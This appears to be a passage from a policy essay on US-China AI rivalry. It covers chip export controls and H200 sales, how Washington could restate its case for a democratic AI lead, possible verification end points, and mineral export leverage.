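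At the start of the meeting, Trump told Xi that they would "never have a problem" while the two of them were in charge, according to CNA. He meant it as a compliment, but it illustrates the commitment problem, because the assurance covers only the time that both leaders are in power. Trump has about two years left in office, and the Democrats won both houses of Congress two weeks before the meeting.

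### Selling chips and restricting them

Selling advanced chips could be a strong signal that the United States does not seek to dominate China, because a government that did would not supply the computing power China lacks. Washington's signals have been confusing. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence. Trump told Fox News that he might allow sales of Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. He also said he would be content for China to get no American chips, though China would then make its own.

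Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened the controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies based in the United States. The rule took effect on the day the two presidents met. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected and that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

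Chinese officials could read the H200 policy as a sign that Washington wants only a limited lead. They could also read it as a way to keep China paying for American chips while staying a generation behind, which would be consistent with seeking lasting dominance. Nvidia profits from each sale, so the desire for profit explains the policy about as well as goodwill does. Trump's remark about Blackwell fits the less friendly reading, because China would always get chips only after Americans had stopped considering them the best.

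The contradictions may come more from disagreement within the American government than from any plan. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent has taken a harder line. An economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* says Chinese officials realise that these divisions are behind the latest restrictions. If so, Chinese officials have learned from the chip policy which Americans to court, but not what the United States as a whole intends.

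China has placed few orders for the H200. Bessent attributes this to China's effort to build its own chips, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. An offer of more dependence, even a sincere one, will not reassure a government that fears dependence. The sales also help China. Anthropic warns that if China can meet some of its own needs with licensed American chips, it can export its older chips to data centres in poorer countries.

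### Restating the democratic lead case

The case for a democratic lead in AI could be made less threatening to China without losing its purpose. To prevent authoritarian lock-in, the democracies have to stop China from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, but they do not have to gain one themselves. An American government that accepted this could drop the word "dominance" and say that its goal is to stop anyone from dominating.

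If the United States stopped saying it wanted "unquestioned" supremacy, that would prove little about its intentions, since a government seeking dominance could also change its language. But it would remove some evidence that the United States seeks dominance. A state that only wanted safety would have no good reason to alarm its rival by announcing such a goal, so the announcement is stronger evidence of its intentions than a promise of restraint would be. Chinese officials also hear what Trump says, though he may mainly be addressing American voters.

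A more serious restatement would limit the lead. Washington could say, for example, that it wanted to be 12 months ahead and would loosen the chip controls if the gap grew. This would fit the claim that America needs the lead as a margin for safety. But the gap would be hard to measure. Anthropic itself estimates only that American models are at least several months ahead. China could hide its best models to get looser controls, and American companies that wanted the controls to stay could play down their lead. Anthropic also expects a lead to compound, so the United States would have to give up part of its advantage repeatedly to keep the gap at 12 months.

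Washington could also state an end point, which none of the five American texts does. It might promise to lift particular controls once both countries had accepted inspections of their largest data centres. That would give China a reason to agree to inspections, and China could judge American sincerity by whether the controls ended. Congress could make the conditions harder to abandon by writing them into law, although a later Congress could repeal the law. An end point that depended on China becoming a democracy would confirm Beijing's fears.

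A promise not to seek regime change is the hardest to make believable. In 1962 President Kennedy pledged that the United States would not invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles. American presidents kept that promise for decades, but in 1963 Kennedy approved new sabotage operations against Cuba. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003 in return for better relations, and in 2011 Western air power helped rebels to overthrow him. A Chinese official could accept that America would not invade and still expect it to undermine the Communist Party in other ways.

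A promise would satisfy Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, only if it also ruled out the information and AI services that Amodei hopes to get past the censors. Many Americans would refuse, with good reason, to help the Party censor Chinese citizens. The two governments may fully understand each other on this point and still want incompatible things.

So Beijing would have little reason to believe Washington if it only restated its case, but it might if Washington also took actions that Beijing could observe. The American government could publish the conditions under which it would raise the limit on chip sales, and then raise it when China met them. Chinese laboratories could answer an American complaint by publishing their safety tests. In 2025, according to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any results, and none had disclosed tests for help with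 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These steps would give away little, so they would prove little at first, but repeating them would let each side build a track record before it risked anything larger.

China would also need a way to respond to a broken promise, and for now it can do so by restricting mineral exports. It has suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension is due to expire in late November 2026. Beijing could let the ban return if Washington broke an agreement on chips.
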